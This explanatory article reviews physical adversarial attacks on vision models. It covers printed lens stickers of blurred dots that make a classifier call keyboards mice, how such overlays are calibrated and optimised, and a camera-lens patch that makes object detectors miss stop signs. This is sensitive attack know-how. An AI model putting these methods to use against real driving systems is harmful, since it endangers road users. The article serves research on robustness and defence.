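The fit needs a good initial guess of the dot's position, partly because the position gradient is uninformative when the rendered dot is far from the real one. A misplaced dot also covers a part of the picture that was already correct, so the score improves if the dot becomes more transparent or takes on the colour of the scene beneath it. Gradient descent can therefore make the dot fade away instead of moving it towards its target. Subtracting one photograph from the other shows roughly where the real dot is, which is good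 enough for the initial guess.

Colour must also be fitted, because the camera records a different colour from the one sent to the printer. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* gives this difference as one reason why printed patches do worse than their digital originals. Li and colleagues modelled it as a linear map, which computes each channel of the observed colour as a weighted sum of the printed ones and has at most a dozen adjustable numbers. They measured 50 printed dots, which is more than enough to determine the map and also averages out some of the noise in individual photographs. That noise is considerable. In the *End-to-End* experiments, most pixels of a camera's image changed over time even when a digital copy of the scene would stay constant.

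### What remains for the attack to choose

After calibration, Li and colleagues limited the colour of each dot to a list of ten and left only its position entirely free.

| Parameter | During calibration | During the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Radius, maximum opacity, falloff exponent | fitted to photographs | fixed |
| Colour | fitted, then linked to the printed colour | one of ten |
| Position | fitted, from a good initial guess | free |

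A short list of colours is more practical than a continuous range because someone can print each colour and check how it looks through the lens. Ten colours and six dots still allow a million colour assignments, even with the dots' positions fixed. Some other physical attacks keep the range continuous and add a penalty to the loss for colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

These limits make the attack weaker. Li and colleagues' unrestricted version, which used dots that could not be printed, fooled the classifier 83% of the time in a digital test on one pair of classes. That result only roughly indicates what the blending formula can do when it isn't limited to what a printer and lens can produce. A high success rate in a digital test is little evidence of how the attack will perform on a real camera unless the overlay's parameters come from measurements.

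### What alpha blending leaves out

A fitted renderer can match the calibration photographs and still be inaccurate for other photographs, because the formula leaves out several things that affect what a camera records. For dots, the most important of these is probably the light level.

Gu and colleagues modelled a dirty lens with an equation much like the blending formula:

I = a · x + c · b

Here a is the share of the scene's light that gets through at each pixel, b describes how strongly the dirt at that point scatters stray light into the camera, and c is the total light falling on the lens, including light from directions that the picture doesn't show. In the blending formula, a is 1 − alpha, and the dot's fixed contribution alpha · γ replaces c · b, so the colour γ is right only as long as c stays the same.

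To test the equation, Gu and colleagues projected shifting chessboard patterns onto a scene and photographed it through a dirty lens. The black squares sent no light, so any brightness there came from scattering. The white squares showed scattering plus the light that had passed through the dirt. They used these two measurements to predict how a fully lit scene would look, with an average error of 0.6%.

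The method could also calibrate a dot. If a pixel under the dot has a value of 0.15 over black and 0.85 over white, the dot transmits the difference, 0.7 of the light, so its opacity is 0.3, and it adds 0.15 of its own. Two photographs are enough in principle, though Gu and colleagues took sixteen of a printed stripe pattern to reduce errors at the edges. Unlike the SSIM fit, this method gives the opacity at each pixel without assuming a formula for the dot's shape.

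They then measured how much c varies, taking the light during calibration as 1. It was about 1.4 in one photograph taken with the lens. In another, it was about 5.5 in the red and green channels and 7.7 in blue, so the stray light was at least four times as strong and also bluer. A dot with an opacity of 0.3 and a dark grey colour of 0.2 adds 0.06 to each pixel. Four times as much stray light would raise this to 0.24, the same as a light grey of 0.8, so an attack that depended on dark dots would add bright ones instead.

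This is a pessimistic estimate for a sticker, because Gu and colleagues covered their lens with house dust and fingerprints, which scatter light strongly, and toner on a clear sheet may well scatter less. The light also varies far less within one setting. In frames from a five-minute video of a park on an overcast day, c stayed between 0.89 and 1.17. So a dot calibrated in an office should look much the same elsewhere in that office, but moving the camera outdoors or pointing it towards a window could change how the dot looks.

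Some dirt simulators make a rough allowance for this. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025), a set of driving images with artificial obstructions, gives its dirt an alpha between 0.1 and 0.3 and makes each patch stronger where the scene behind it is bright. The NASA model leaves out bright artefacts and only multiplies each pixel by the share of light transmitted, which amounts to making every dot black. In *Seeing through Unclear Glass*, Li and Cao (2025) describe both blocked and scattered light for mud and dirt on window panes. They point out that most methods for cleaning up such pictures were trained on synthetic examples, so errors in the formulas affect that field too.

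Strong light sources also cause problems. When the sun is in view, light reflects between the parts of the lens and produces flare, which is directional and depends on the sun's position. Gu and colleagues could only partially remove dirt from such pictures. *Veiling glare* is a milder and more general effect, in which light from bright objects scatters inside the camera and lowers contrast across the whole image. *Veiling Glare in High Dynamic Range Imaging* (2007) traces it to the optics, the camera body and the sensor. The blending formula computes each pixel from that pixel alone, so it cannot make a lamp in one corner wash out a dot in another. A scratch needs a different model because it spreads light into streaks.

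Sensor saturation can make the renderer draw a dot that the camera would not record. A sensor records any light above its maximum as 1. If a window behind the keyboard is twice as bright as that maximum, the clean photograph records it as 1. A black dot with an opacity of 0.3 cuts the light from 2 to 1.4, which is still above the maximum, so the camera records 1 again and the dot is invisible. The renderer works only from the clean photograph, so it draws a spot with a value of 0.7. The optimiser could then rely on a dark spot that will not appear in a real photograph.

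The camera's image signal processor turns the sensor's raw readings into a finished picture. *All You Need is RAW* (2021) notes that hardware processors are proprietary and not differentiable, so an attacker usually can't apply the chain rule through the real one. The processor's adjustments can also depend on the whole picture. For example, a camera with automatic exposure may respond to several dark dots by brightening everything, including the parts no dot touches, so photographs of single dots will not show how the camera reacts to six.

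*Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) shows that an attack can be specific to one camera. It used a neural network as a differentiable approximation of the camera's processor, and found perturbations that fooled a classifier when images passed through one camera's processing or optics but not another's. Targeted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. The method searched for perturbations that depend on the camera, so its success does not imply that broad, blurry dots are equally sensitive to the choice of camera.

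An attacker could put many of these effects into the renderer. *DiffPhysCam* (2025) is a differentiable camera simulator that includes exposure, sensor noise and vignetting, the darkening of a picture towards its corners. After calibration to a real camera, its synthetic pictures of a colour chart agreed well with real ones on all three effects. Calibrating such a simulator takes longer because there are more parameters to measure.

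### Evidence from three-dimensional renderers

The best measurements of how much damage such omissions do come from attacks on three-dimensional objects, mainly patterns that hide a car from an object detector, a program that finds and labels objects in a picture. Researchers designing these attacks choose between physically based renderers, such as those in driving simulators, which produce convincing light and shadow but usually give no gradients, and differentiable renderers, which give gradients but simplify the lighting.

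Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) combined a differentiable renderer with the driving simulator CARLA in *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*. The differentiable renderer draws the parts of the car that carry the pattern, and CARLA draws everything else. A mask joins the two pictures by alpha blending, with every opacity either 0 or 1. They printed the resulting pattern, stuck it on a 1:20 scale model and filmed the model on a turntable. For comparison they made another pattern with the differentiable renderer alone. The table gives the share of frames in which each detector still found the car.

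| Detector | Unmodified car | Differentiable renderer alone | Both renderers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 81.8% | 50.0% | 9.1% |
| YOLOv3 | 62.5% | 78.4% | 1.1% |
| SSD | 84.1% | 77.3% | 70.5% |
| DETR | 80.7% | 39.8% | 20.5% |
| DINO | 58.0% | 31.8% | 12.5% |
| DDQ | 78.4% | 28.4% | 14.8% |

The pattern from the simpler renderer was worse against every detector, and YOLOv3 found the car more often with that pattern than without it. The size of the gap is uncertain. All the percentages are multiples of 1/88, which suggests that each comes from 88 frames of one toy car, with one printed pattern per method. Keeping the pattern from stretching over the car's curves helped almost as much as the realistic renderer. When both renderers were used without that step, detection rates rose to 45.5% for Faster R-CNN and 79.5% for YOLOv3. The attack was sensitive to quite small differences between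 the digital pattern and the physical one.

Other papers combine the two kinds of renderer differently. *DTA* (2022) trains a differentiable network to imitate a photorealistic renderer, and *TACO* (2024) passes the output of a differentiable renderer through a network that makes it look more realistic. In both cases, the accuracy of the network's imitation limits the accuracy of the gradient.

*Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system called UNDREAM. It renders the scene in the game engine Unreal and computes the target model's loss from that realistic image, rather than from an imitation of it. The gradient then passes through a copy of the scene in Mitsuba, a differentiable renderer, to update the object's surface pattern, which goes back into Unreal for the next round. The loss is therefore accurate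 for the simulated scene, and only the direction of each update is approximate.

Phute and colleagues report that this reduced classification accuracy from 100% to 9.5%. They set no limit on how visible the pattern could be and tested it only in simulation. They also give no figure for the same attack without Unreal, so it is unclear how much the realism contributes. The idea would also apply to lens dots, with the loss computed from real photographs and the gradient from the blending formula, but each round would require printing a new sticker.

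A more realistic renderer still leaves a gap between simulated and real results. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a renderer's ability to reproduce real scenes largely limits how well a physical attack can work. When they moved several older attacks to their own differentiable renderer, which models how surfaces reflect direct and indirect light, the attacks improved. But their own pattern succeeded on 77% to 82% of pictures in the CARLA simulator, depending on the group of detectors, and on 66% to 73% of pictures of a real 1:18 scale model. They attribute the loss of about ten points mainly to differences between CARLA's scenes and the places where they filmed.

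These numbers don't transfer directly to a lens sticker, where the task is easier. Light falls differently on a car's door and roof, and the pattern changes shape as the car turns. A dot on the lens avoids both effects because it stays at the same distance and angle from the sensor. It is also already smooth, whereas Liu, Wang and colleagues had to penalise abrupt colour changes because cameras lose fine detail. Removing that penalty made their results 13 to 14 points worse. Stray light, saturation and the camera's processing still affect both stickers and cars.

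The *End-to-End* study draws the stronger conclusion that attackers must optimise patches in the physical world, with a real camera in the loop, because a patch that works digitally may fail physically. The keyboard sticker is evidence against this as a general rule, since Li and colleagues chose its dots entirely by computer and the printed version still worked. However, the sticker had only six dots, of a size and opacity already measured through the same kind of lens, whereas a patch has thousands of pixels whose colours can each come out wrong.

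## How are the positions and colours of the dots chosen?

Li and colleagues looked for the positions and colours that give the highest average score over 1,000 ImageNet photographs of keyboards. A photograph's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the classifier's mouse probability to its keyboard probability.

The score does not depend on the other 998 labels, so it can be high even when the targeted attack has failed. For example, if the classifier gives a photograph probabilities of 0.01 for keyboard, 0.2 for mouse and 0.5 for typewriter keyboard, the score is +3.0, but the classifier's answer is "typewriter keyboard".

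The average score can also rise without any more photographs being labelled "mouse". Raising one photograph's score from +2 to +5 adds three points to the total even if the classifier already labelled it "mouse", while raising another's from −0.5 to +0.5 adds only one point but may change its label. So the overlay with the best average score may not be the one that fools the classifier most often. A search could count the "mouse" labels directly, but most tiny movements of a dot leave that count unchanged, so it has no useful gradient.

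### Averaging over changes of view

Attacks on physical objects usually include random changes of view in the average. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced this method and named it expectation over transformation, or EOT. The attacker chooses a range of random changes t, such as rotations, rescaling, lighting and camera noise, and looks for the altered picture or surface pattern x′ that maximises

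average over t of [ log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · distance(t(x′), t(x)) ]

P is the probability of the attacker's label, the distance measures how visible the alteration is, and λ sets how much visibility counts. Each optimisation step draws new random changes and calculates the gradient through them.

Athalye and colleagues used this method to design the surface of a 3D-printed turtle. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times and a turtle twice. It also labelled a baseball designed this way an espresso 59 times. In general, the wider the range of views, the larger the alteration had to be. With a lens sticker, the attacker can't make each dot more opaque to cover a wider range, because the optics fix its opacity, and so has to add dots or accept a lower success rate.

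For a sticker in the scene, the random changes move the sticker as well. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026), which attacks models that control robots from camera images, draws a new random position for its patch throughout 3,500 optimisation steps. An overlay on the lens stays at the same pixels while the scene moves behind it. The program therefore has to transform the photograph first and draw the dots afterwards:

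average over x and t of [ score of π(t(x)) ]

Reversing the order, t(π(x)), would rotate and shift the dots along with the keyboard, and the optimiser would prepare for movements that never happen.

If the camera turns slightly to the right, the keyboard moves left in the picture, and a dot that covered the space bar may now cover the arrow keys. The dots therefore can't depend on hiding a particular key. Li and colleagues relied on the variety of their 1,000 photographs, which show different keyboards from different angles, and added no artificial transformations. Photographers tend to put their subject near the middle, though, so dots chosen on such photographs may work less well when the keyboard is at the edge of the frame.

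One random change should shift all the dots together, because a person who sticks the overlay on by hand will place it slightly off. An attacker could prepare for this by averaging over small shifts of this kind.

### The greedy search

Li and colleagues chose the dots one at a time:

1. Start with no dots.
2. For the first dot, try each of the ten colours at each point of a 45-by-45 grid, with points 5 pixels apart. Keep the combination with the highest average score.
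3. Do the same for the second dot with the first in place, and continue through the sixth.
4. Go back to the first dot and repeat the whole sweep, until the score stops improving.
5. Fine-tune the positions by gradient descent, one dot at a time. The colours stay as they are.

The positions and colours are chosen by a greedy coordinate search, which adjusts one dot at a time and takes the best option at each step without planning ahead. Each dot has 20,250 possible settings, so six dots have about 7 × 10²⁵ combinations, which is too many to try. Searching dot by dot reduces this to 121,500 settings per sweep.

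Once all the dots are in place, the search can never make the score worse, because a dot's current setting is always among those it tries. It can still get stuck, because it moves only one dot at a time. Suppose two dots on the left of the picture score 1.0 together, moving either one to the right gives 0.8, and moving both gives 1.5. Either single move lowers the score, so the search leaves both dots on the left and misses the better arrangement. Starting again from random arrangements would help, and so would trying a few pairs of dots together.

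Li and colleagues chose the ten colours in a separate test. They put single dots of different colours at random places in pictures and kept the colours that most often made the classifier give a wrong answer. The test counted any wrong answer, so it may have rejected a colour that rarely causes errors but is good at making the classifier answer "mouse".

The last step makes only small corrections, because every position within the grid is at most 2.5 pixels from a grid point in each direction. For a white dot with a radius of 40 pixels and an opacity of 0.3 on a grey background, moving 2.5 pixels changes no pixel by more than about 0.008, or two brightness levels out of 256. Many pixels change at once, so the score can still improve a little, but a sticker placed by hand will probably miss its intended position by more than 2.5 pixels.

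### What the search costs

One dot has 45 · 45 · 10 = 20,250 possible settings. Scoring each on 1,000 photographs takes about 20 million runs of the classifier, and a sweep over six dots takes about 120 million. On hardware that classifies 2,000 pictures a second, a sweep would take 17 hours, and the search needs at least two sweeps to confirm that the score has stopped improving.

A gradient step takes far less computation than the search for a single dot. If a step takes as much computation as classifying each photograph three times, the search takes as much as 6,750 gradient steps on the full set of photographs.

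In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) pasted ten ready-made opaque patches onto ImageNet photographs at closely spaced positions and recorded how ResNet-50 classified each image. This search took over 100 million classifications, about as many as one sweep for a six-dot sticker.

Scoring the settings on fewer photographs would take proportionally less computation, but the scores would be less reliable. If the difference in score between two settings has a standard deviation of 0.5 across photographs, the average difference has a standard error of 0.016 with 1,000 photographs and 0.07 with 50.

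That seems tolerable for a single comparison, but the search picks the best of 20,250 settings, so the chosen setting's score is partly due to luck. If the errors were independent, the luckiest setting would look about four standard errors better than it is, or 0.28 with 50 photographs. The real bias is smaller because neighbouring positions produce nearly the same picture and so have nearly the same error.

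A two-stage search avoids most of this problem. The attacker could score all 20,250 settings on 50 photographs, then rescore the best 200 on all 1,000. This takes 1.2 million classifications per dot, 6% of the original number. Spacing the grid points 15 pixels apart would also reduce the number of positions from 2,025 to 225. Because the dots are so wide, a finer search around the best points should recover most of what the coarser grid misses.

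Gradient methods tolerate small samples better than greedy searches do. In a gradient method, an unlucky sample moves the pattern slightly in the wrong direction and later samples correct it, whereas in a greedy search it can put a dot on the wrong side of the picture until the next sweep. Athalye and colleagues averaged over only 40 views at each step when designing their 3D objects, and reused up to 80% of them in the next step because new poses were slow to render.

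Gradients could also shorten the list of positions to test. For a faint dot, the change in the score is approximately the sum over all pixels of g · alpha · (γ − x), where g is the derivative of the score with respect to the pixel. One backward pass per photograph gives g at every pixel, and the program can then estimate the effect of a dot at every grid point and in every colour without running the classifier again. The estimate is based on the score changing in proportion to the dot's opacity. At an opacity of 0.3 it could be badly wrong, so the attacker would still need to run the classifier on the most promising settings.

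### Why a differentiable renderer was not enough

Li and colleagues said they did not use gradient descent from the start because the colours had to come from a list of ten, and because the score had many peaks and valleys as a function of the dots' positions, with no natural starting point.

Unlike the grid search, which needs no starting point, gradient-based optimisation gives a result that depends largely on where it starts, because the position gradient only reflects nearby positions. The dots have to be visible at the start, because an invisible dot has a position gradient of zero. If all six dots start in the same place with the same colour, their gradients point in the same direction and they tend to move together.

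*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) has the best measurements of how poorly this can work. They rotated photographs by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to a tenth of their width to find the combination most likely to make a classifier fail. The search covered only three numbers (the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts), and their program could differentiate the loss with respect to all of them. The table shows how often a ResNet-50 still classified ImageNet photographs correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

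| Method | Effort per photograph | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No rotation or shift | none | 76.0% |
| One random setting | 1 trial | 63.4% |
| Gradient method from a random start | 200 steps | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random settings | 10 trials | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 775 trials | 31.4% |

When Engstrom and colleagues searched for rotations and shifts that fool a classifier, two hundred gradient steps did hardly better than one random setting, and slightly worse on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Plots of the loss for individual photographs showed many low peaks, where a gradient method stops. For handwritten digits, the plots showed fewer peaks but large flat areas, which gave the method no direction. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed that grid search finds more damaging rotations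 and shifts than gradient methods do.

Dots should be easier to optimise than this, because shifting a photograph moves all its sharp edges, whereas moving a blurred dot changes each pixel gradually. Averaging over 1,000 photographs also smooths out peaks that occur for only one of them. So the table shows that gradients can fail badly even with three parameters, but it doesn't show that they fail as badly for dots.

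A sticker's effectiveness also peaks at several separate positions. In *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches*, Wei, Ruan and colleagues (2023) tried a sticker at every point of a grid on each of 100 face photographs. The positions that fooled face recognition models clustered in particular regions of the face.

A patch's position can make a large difference to how often it works. Kimhi and colleagues found that a patch with an electric guitar pattern, covering 5% of the picture, fooled ResNet-50 on 32% of photographs when placed at random. For 94% of photographs, at least one position worked. That position could differ between photographs, which isn't possible for a lens sticker, and the patches were opaque. The best of the four fixed offsets from the centre that they compared worked on only 27% of photographs, fewer than random placement.

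Renderers can also give poor gradients. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) searched for positions and rotations of 3D objects, such as a school bus, that would make a classifier output a chosen wrong label. Random search succeeded in 78% of attempts. A second method started from the best random result and estimated the gradient by changing each parameter slightly and comparing the scores, which raised the rate to 92%. A third method also started from the best random result but took its gradients from a differentiable renderer, and reached only 32%.

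Alcorn and colleagues caution that the last figure isn't directly comparable, because the two renderers differed in lighting and detail. They also found the differentiable renderer's gradients surprisingly noisy. That renderer approximated gradients to handle hard edges. A soft, alpha-blended dot has an exact gradient, so a camera-sticker attack should avoid the noise.

### Remedies for local peaks and fixed colours

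The simplest remedy for local peaks is to start several times from random positions and keep the best result. If one start in five leads to a good peak, ten starts have an 89% chance of finding one. This works less well as the number of dots grows. If each of six dots independently had a one-in-five chance of ending up in a good position, only one start in about 16,000 would get all of them right. A dot-by-dot search avoids this by looking for one good position at a time.

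Wei and colleagues instead optimised a probability distribution over positions, made of several bell curves. Each curve can settle on a different peak, and an extra term in the objective rewards spread to keep the curves from shrinking to a point. A wide curve also samples positions far from its centre, so its gradient reflects a larger area than a single sticker's gradient does. Fischer and Ritschel's averaging over random shifts works for the same reason.

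The usual way to choose colours from a fixed list is continuous relaxation, which lets them vary smoothly during the optimisation and makes them discrete again later. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) used it in *Adversarial Camouflage* to design stripes and chevrons that a person could paint on their face to avoid recognition. Gradient descent adjusted the pattern's colours, angle and width, but every ten steps the program moved each colour to within 4 brightness levels, out of 256, of the nearest colour on the list. They ran the optimisation ten times per model from random starting patterns to reduce the effect of local peaks.

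This procedure can keep a colour from changing. To switch from red to orange, for example, a colour has to get more than halfway there within ten steps, or the program resets it to red. This may partly explain why the restricted patterns were so much weaker. One face recognition model, TransFace, was still 96% accurate on faces with the best restricted chevrons, compared with 47% with unrestricted ones. The list also excludes colours that might have worked better, and Borsukiewicz and colleagues did not measure the two effects separately.

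With only ten colours, an attacker hardly needs relaxation. Trying all ten for one dot at a fixed position on 1,000 photographs takes 10,000 classifications, a tiny fraction of the number needed for the grid search. Most of the computation goes into finding the position.

### Choosing between gradients and search

Several properties of an attack determine which method suits it:

| | Favours gradients | Favours search |
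|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | thousands, such as the pixels of a patch | a few, such as a position and an angle |
| Shape of the loss | smooth, with most peaks about equally good | many unequal peaks, flat areas or jumps |
| Type of choice | continuous values | options from a list |
| Access to the model | weights | scores are enough |

Differentiable rendering saves much more computation for detailed patterns than for a few dots, mostly because detailed patterns have more parameters. Without a differentiable renderer, an attacker can estimate each derivative by moving one parameter slightly in both directions, which takes two evaluations per parameter. The twelve coordinates of a six-dot sticker therefore need 24 evaluations of the average score, or 24,000 classifications. Differentiating through the renderer takes the equivalent of about 3,000 classifications, one eighth as many.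 A colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500 values and would need 15,000 evaluations per step, while the computation needed for differentiating stays roughly the same.

A scratch on a lens can be described with even fewer parameters. The one modelled by He and colleagues has four, and their evolutionary search produced a stronger effect after 100 evaluations than a gradient-based method did after 450.

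Many attacks optimise the pattern with gradients and choose its position by some kind of search. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020) updates a patch's pixels by gradient descent and its position by testing moves up, down, left or right, with three random restarts. *InfraQR* (2026) tries a neutral patch at various places along the edge of the picture, keeps the position that disrupts recognition most, then optimises the pattern there. *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Based Cargo Occupancy Estimation via Differentiable 3D Simulation* (2025) has a differentiable 3D renderer but picks the patch's position by sampling from the visible surfaces of a truck trailer.

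In *InfraPatch*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a short search for the position improves the attack. They optimised a grey patch for ten steps at each of up to five random positions. If none had succeeded by then, they continued from the most promising one. This raised the targeted success rate from 88.5% to 95.2% on one model and from 75.7% to 86.0% on another, compared with optimising at a single random position. The comparison slightly favours the search, which could use up to 340 gradient steps per picture, while the single position had 300. A third model was so vulnerable that the position made no difference.

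The same division appears in black-box attacks, where the attacker has to estimate gradients from scores or do without them. *Sparse-RS* (2020) changes both the pattern and the position at random. Its untargeted version tries four changes to the pattern for every change of position, within a limit of 10,000 queries to the model per picture. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) estimates gradients for the pixels and chooses positions by favouring those that have worked well so far, while still trying others. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) estimates the gradient from 20 random pairs of changes at each step and needs about 6,000 queries for a patch.

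The grid search for dots also needs only the model's scores, so in principle it would work on a black-box model. But each sweep takes 120 million queries, which is impractical against any service that charges for queries or limits them. An attacker could instead run the search on a similar model and hope the sticker also works on the target.

Li and colleagues published no results for gradient descent alone on printable dots, so it is unclear how much their grid search improved the attack. They used gradient descent alone for the unrestricted dots that fooled the classifier 83% of the time. Those dots could have any colour or opacity and a radius from 1 to 60 pixels. This freedom may make local peaks less of an obstacle, because a dot can grow until it reaches a sensitive part of the picture and then shrink around it. In *The Translucent Patch* (2020), Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues later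 relied on gradients to design a patch that covers a camera lens and hides stop signs from object detectors.

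## What do attacks optimised entirely by gradient descent achieve?

Zolfi and colleagues used gradient descent to choose every free property of the lens patch that hides stop signs. When they printed it and put it on a webcam, an object detector missed 42% of the stop signs, compared with 21% for a patch whose shapes had random positions and colours.

Unlike a classifier, an object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. The detector in these experiments, YOLOv5, considers thousands of candidate boxes in each picture and reports those whose confidence exceeds a threshold. To hide a stop sign, the overlay therefore has to lower the confidence of every candidate box around the sign below that threshold. Zolfi and colleagues also wanted the detector to keep finding other objects in the picture, such as cars and pedestrians.

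### A patch of blurred ovals

The patch consists of several blurred ovals on a clear sheet. The renderer uses alpha blending, as it does for round dots, but the opacity follows a different formula:

alpha = a_max · (1 − s · d^β)

As before, d is the squared distance from the centre divided by the squared radius, so it is 1 at the edge. The number s is the fraction of the maximum opacity lost at the edge. Zolfi and colleagues used s = 0.9 and β = 2.5. With a maximum opacity of 0.4, these values give an opacity of 0.39 halfway from the centre to the edge, 0.31 three quarters of the way and 0.04 at the edge. The shape stops there, whereas the exponential formula for round dots has no cutoff.

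An affine transformation, which can shift and slant a shape, sets each oval's position and outline. It moves a point (u, v) of a round template to

(u + sh_x · v + x_c, sh_y · u + v + y_c)

Here x_c and y_c are the coordinates of the centre, and sh_x and sh_y are the shears, which slant the shape. A shear of 0.5 in one direction turns a circle into a tilted oval about 1.6 times as long as it is wide. Zolfi and colleagues used the transformation because whole-number pixel coordinates have no gradient, whereas x_c and y_c can change by any small amount. Li, Schmidt and Kolter's formula for round dots already accepts fractional centres, so the transformation mainly adds the shear.

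Each oval has eight free parameters: two coordinates, a radius, two shears and three colour values, so a patch with eight ovals has 64. Zolfi and colleagues set the maximum opacity, s and β by hand. They let the radius vary within limits and set the lower limit at the smallest shape their printer could produce. The lens also limits how narrow a spot can be, because shrinking a tiny dot makes its spot in the image fainter but not much narrower. The renderer may therefore draw small, strong spots that the camera would never record.

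### The four-part loss

Gradient descent minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Target confidence | probability that a box contains an object, times probability that the object is a stop sign | 0.74 |
| Box overlap | how well the predicted box matches the true one | 0.15 |
| Other classes | average change in the detector's confidence in other objects | 0.10 |
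| Printability | distance of the patch's colours from printable ones | 0.01 |

The first term is a product because YOLOv5 gives each candidate box two scores. If both fall to 0.6, the product is 0.36, and a detector with a threshold of 0.4 drops the box. Zolfi and colleagues also tried lowering the scores individually, but only lowering their product gave adequate results.

Box overlap is the area that two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. If the predicted box is the right size but shifted sideways by half its width, the overlap is 1/3. Minimising this term favours patches that displace the box even when they cannot suppress it.

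The third term works against the first two. A very dark patch would hide the stop signs, but it would also change the detector's confidence in everything else, which the third term penalises.

The last term is the non-printability score, which comes from earlier work on adversarial eyeglass frames. For each colour in the patch, it finds the nearest colour on a list of printable ones and adds up the distances:

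sum over patch colours of [ distance to the nearest printable colour ]

If the optimiser produces a red of (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and the nearest printable red is (0.8, 0.15, 0.1), the distance is 0.11. The penalty keeps colours continuous, so gradient descent can adjust them together with the positions, which Li, Schmidt and Kolter's list of ten colours did not allow. However, the optimiser can still produce an unprintable colour if that lowers the rest of the loss enough. The penalty also does not measure how a printed colour looks through the lens, which Li, Schmidt and Kolter measured separately.

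Zolfi and colleagues started from random values and updated all the ovals with Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter. They used a grid search to choose the weights of the loss, but not the ovals. Their data were about 1,750 photographs of stop signs from three collections of road images. They optimised the patch on two collections and tested it on the third, so it could not have been fitted to peculiarities of the test videos.

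### How well the patch hides stop signs

In the digital test, Zolfi and colleagues measured average precision, which combines how many of the real signs the detector finds with how many of its detections are correct, across all confidence thresholds. A perfect detector scores 100%. A patch with eight ovals and a maximum opacity of 0.4 reduced average precision for stop signs from 95.17% to 52.7%. For seven other classes, including cars, people and traffic lights, it fell from 100% to 82.69%. The starting value is 100% because the test treated YOLOv5's own detections on the clean pictures as the correct answers for those classes. A random patch lowered average precision for the other classes by about ten points less than the optimised patch did.

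More ovals hid more stop signs but also more of everything else. These results are for a maximum opacity of 0.4:

| Number of ovals | Average precision, stop signs | Average precision, other classes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91.2% | 95.4% |
| 5 | 77.5% | 91.7% |
| 7 | 65.0% | 83.2% |
| 10 | 53.1% | 77.7% |
| 15 | 47.9% | 72.5% |

Raising the opacity of an eight-oval patch had a similar effect:

| Maximum opacity | Average precision, stop signs | Average precision, other classes |
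|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93.9% | 98.3% |
| 0.3 | 70.1% | 88.3% |
| 0.5 | 51.8% | 81.9% |
| 0.7 | 38.6% | 78.8% |
| 0.9 | 36.6% | 70.5% |

The main eight-oval patch did better than the ten-oval patch on both measures, hiding slightly more stop signs and fewer other objects. Ten ovals should do almost as well as eight, because two of them could shrink to the minimum size. Probably either gradient descent settled on a poor arrangement in the ten-oval run, or the loss weights suited eight ovals better. Raising the opacity also has an uneven effect, lowering average precision for stop signs by 17 points between 0.3 and 0.4 but by only one point between 0.4 and 0.5. Differences of a few points between single runs therefore mean little.

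The patch also worked on two detectors that Zolfi and colleagues had not used to design it:

| Detector | Stop signs, clean | Stop signs, patch | Other classes, clean | Other classes, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 (used for the design) | 95.2% | 52.7% | 100% | 82.7% |
| YOLOv2 | 81.5% | 57.4% | 59.1% | 54.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.3% | 54.5% | 78.3% | 70.4% |

Average precision for stop signs fell by 40 points on Faster R-CNN, almost as much as on YOLOv5. This is a good result for an attacker who doesn't know which detector a car uses. But the comparison doesn't include a random patch, so part of the drop may come from obstruction that any eight ovals would cause.

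### The printed patch

For the physical test, Zolfi and colleagues printed the patch on a transparent sheet of 0.6 by 0.33 inches (15 by 8 mm) and put it on a Logitech C930 webcam. The webcam filmed the test videos on a 21-inch computer screen. The researchers counted an object as missed if the detector's confidence in it was 0.4 or lower.

| Patch | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
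| Optimised | 42.27% | 21.54% |
| Random | 20.57% | 19.27% |
| Plain red | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| Plain cyan | 98.9% | 81.6% |

Optimisation raised the share of stop signs the detector missed from 21% to 42%, but raised the share of other objects it missed by only two percentage points. This difference is the best evidence that the optimised pattern still worked after printing, since a patch that merely blocked more of the view would have hidden more of everything. The plain sheets hid far more stop signs, but they also made the detector miss almost all other objects.

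Zolfi and colleagues' attack lowered average precision by 42.47 points in digital tests, and in physical tests the detector missed 42.27% of stop signs at a single threshold. Their introduction presents both figures as decreases in average precision, but they measure different things, so their similarity is a coincidence.

These measures can differ widely. Suppose a patch lowers the detector's confidence in every stop sign from 0.9 to 0.3, and all false detections score below 0.3. Average precision stays the same because the real signs still rank above the false ones, but a detector with a threshold of 0.4 would miss every sign. So the two figures do not show that the patch kept its full effect when it was printed.

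Filming a screen tests the printing, the lens and the webcam, but it leaves out most of the variation in outdoor light. A screen is much dimmer than a sunlit street, and no sunlight hits the lens from outside the frame. Stray light can considerably change the apparent colour of a printed dot, so the patch might do worse on a real road.

The share of missed signs may also understate the danger in some scenes. Zolfi and colleagues noticed that in most scenes the detector found the stop sign, but very late. A car that recognises a sign only in the last few frames has little time to brake.

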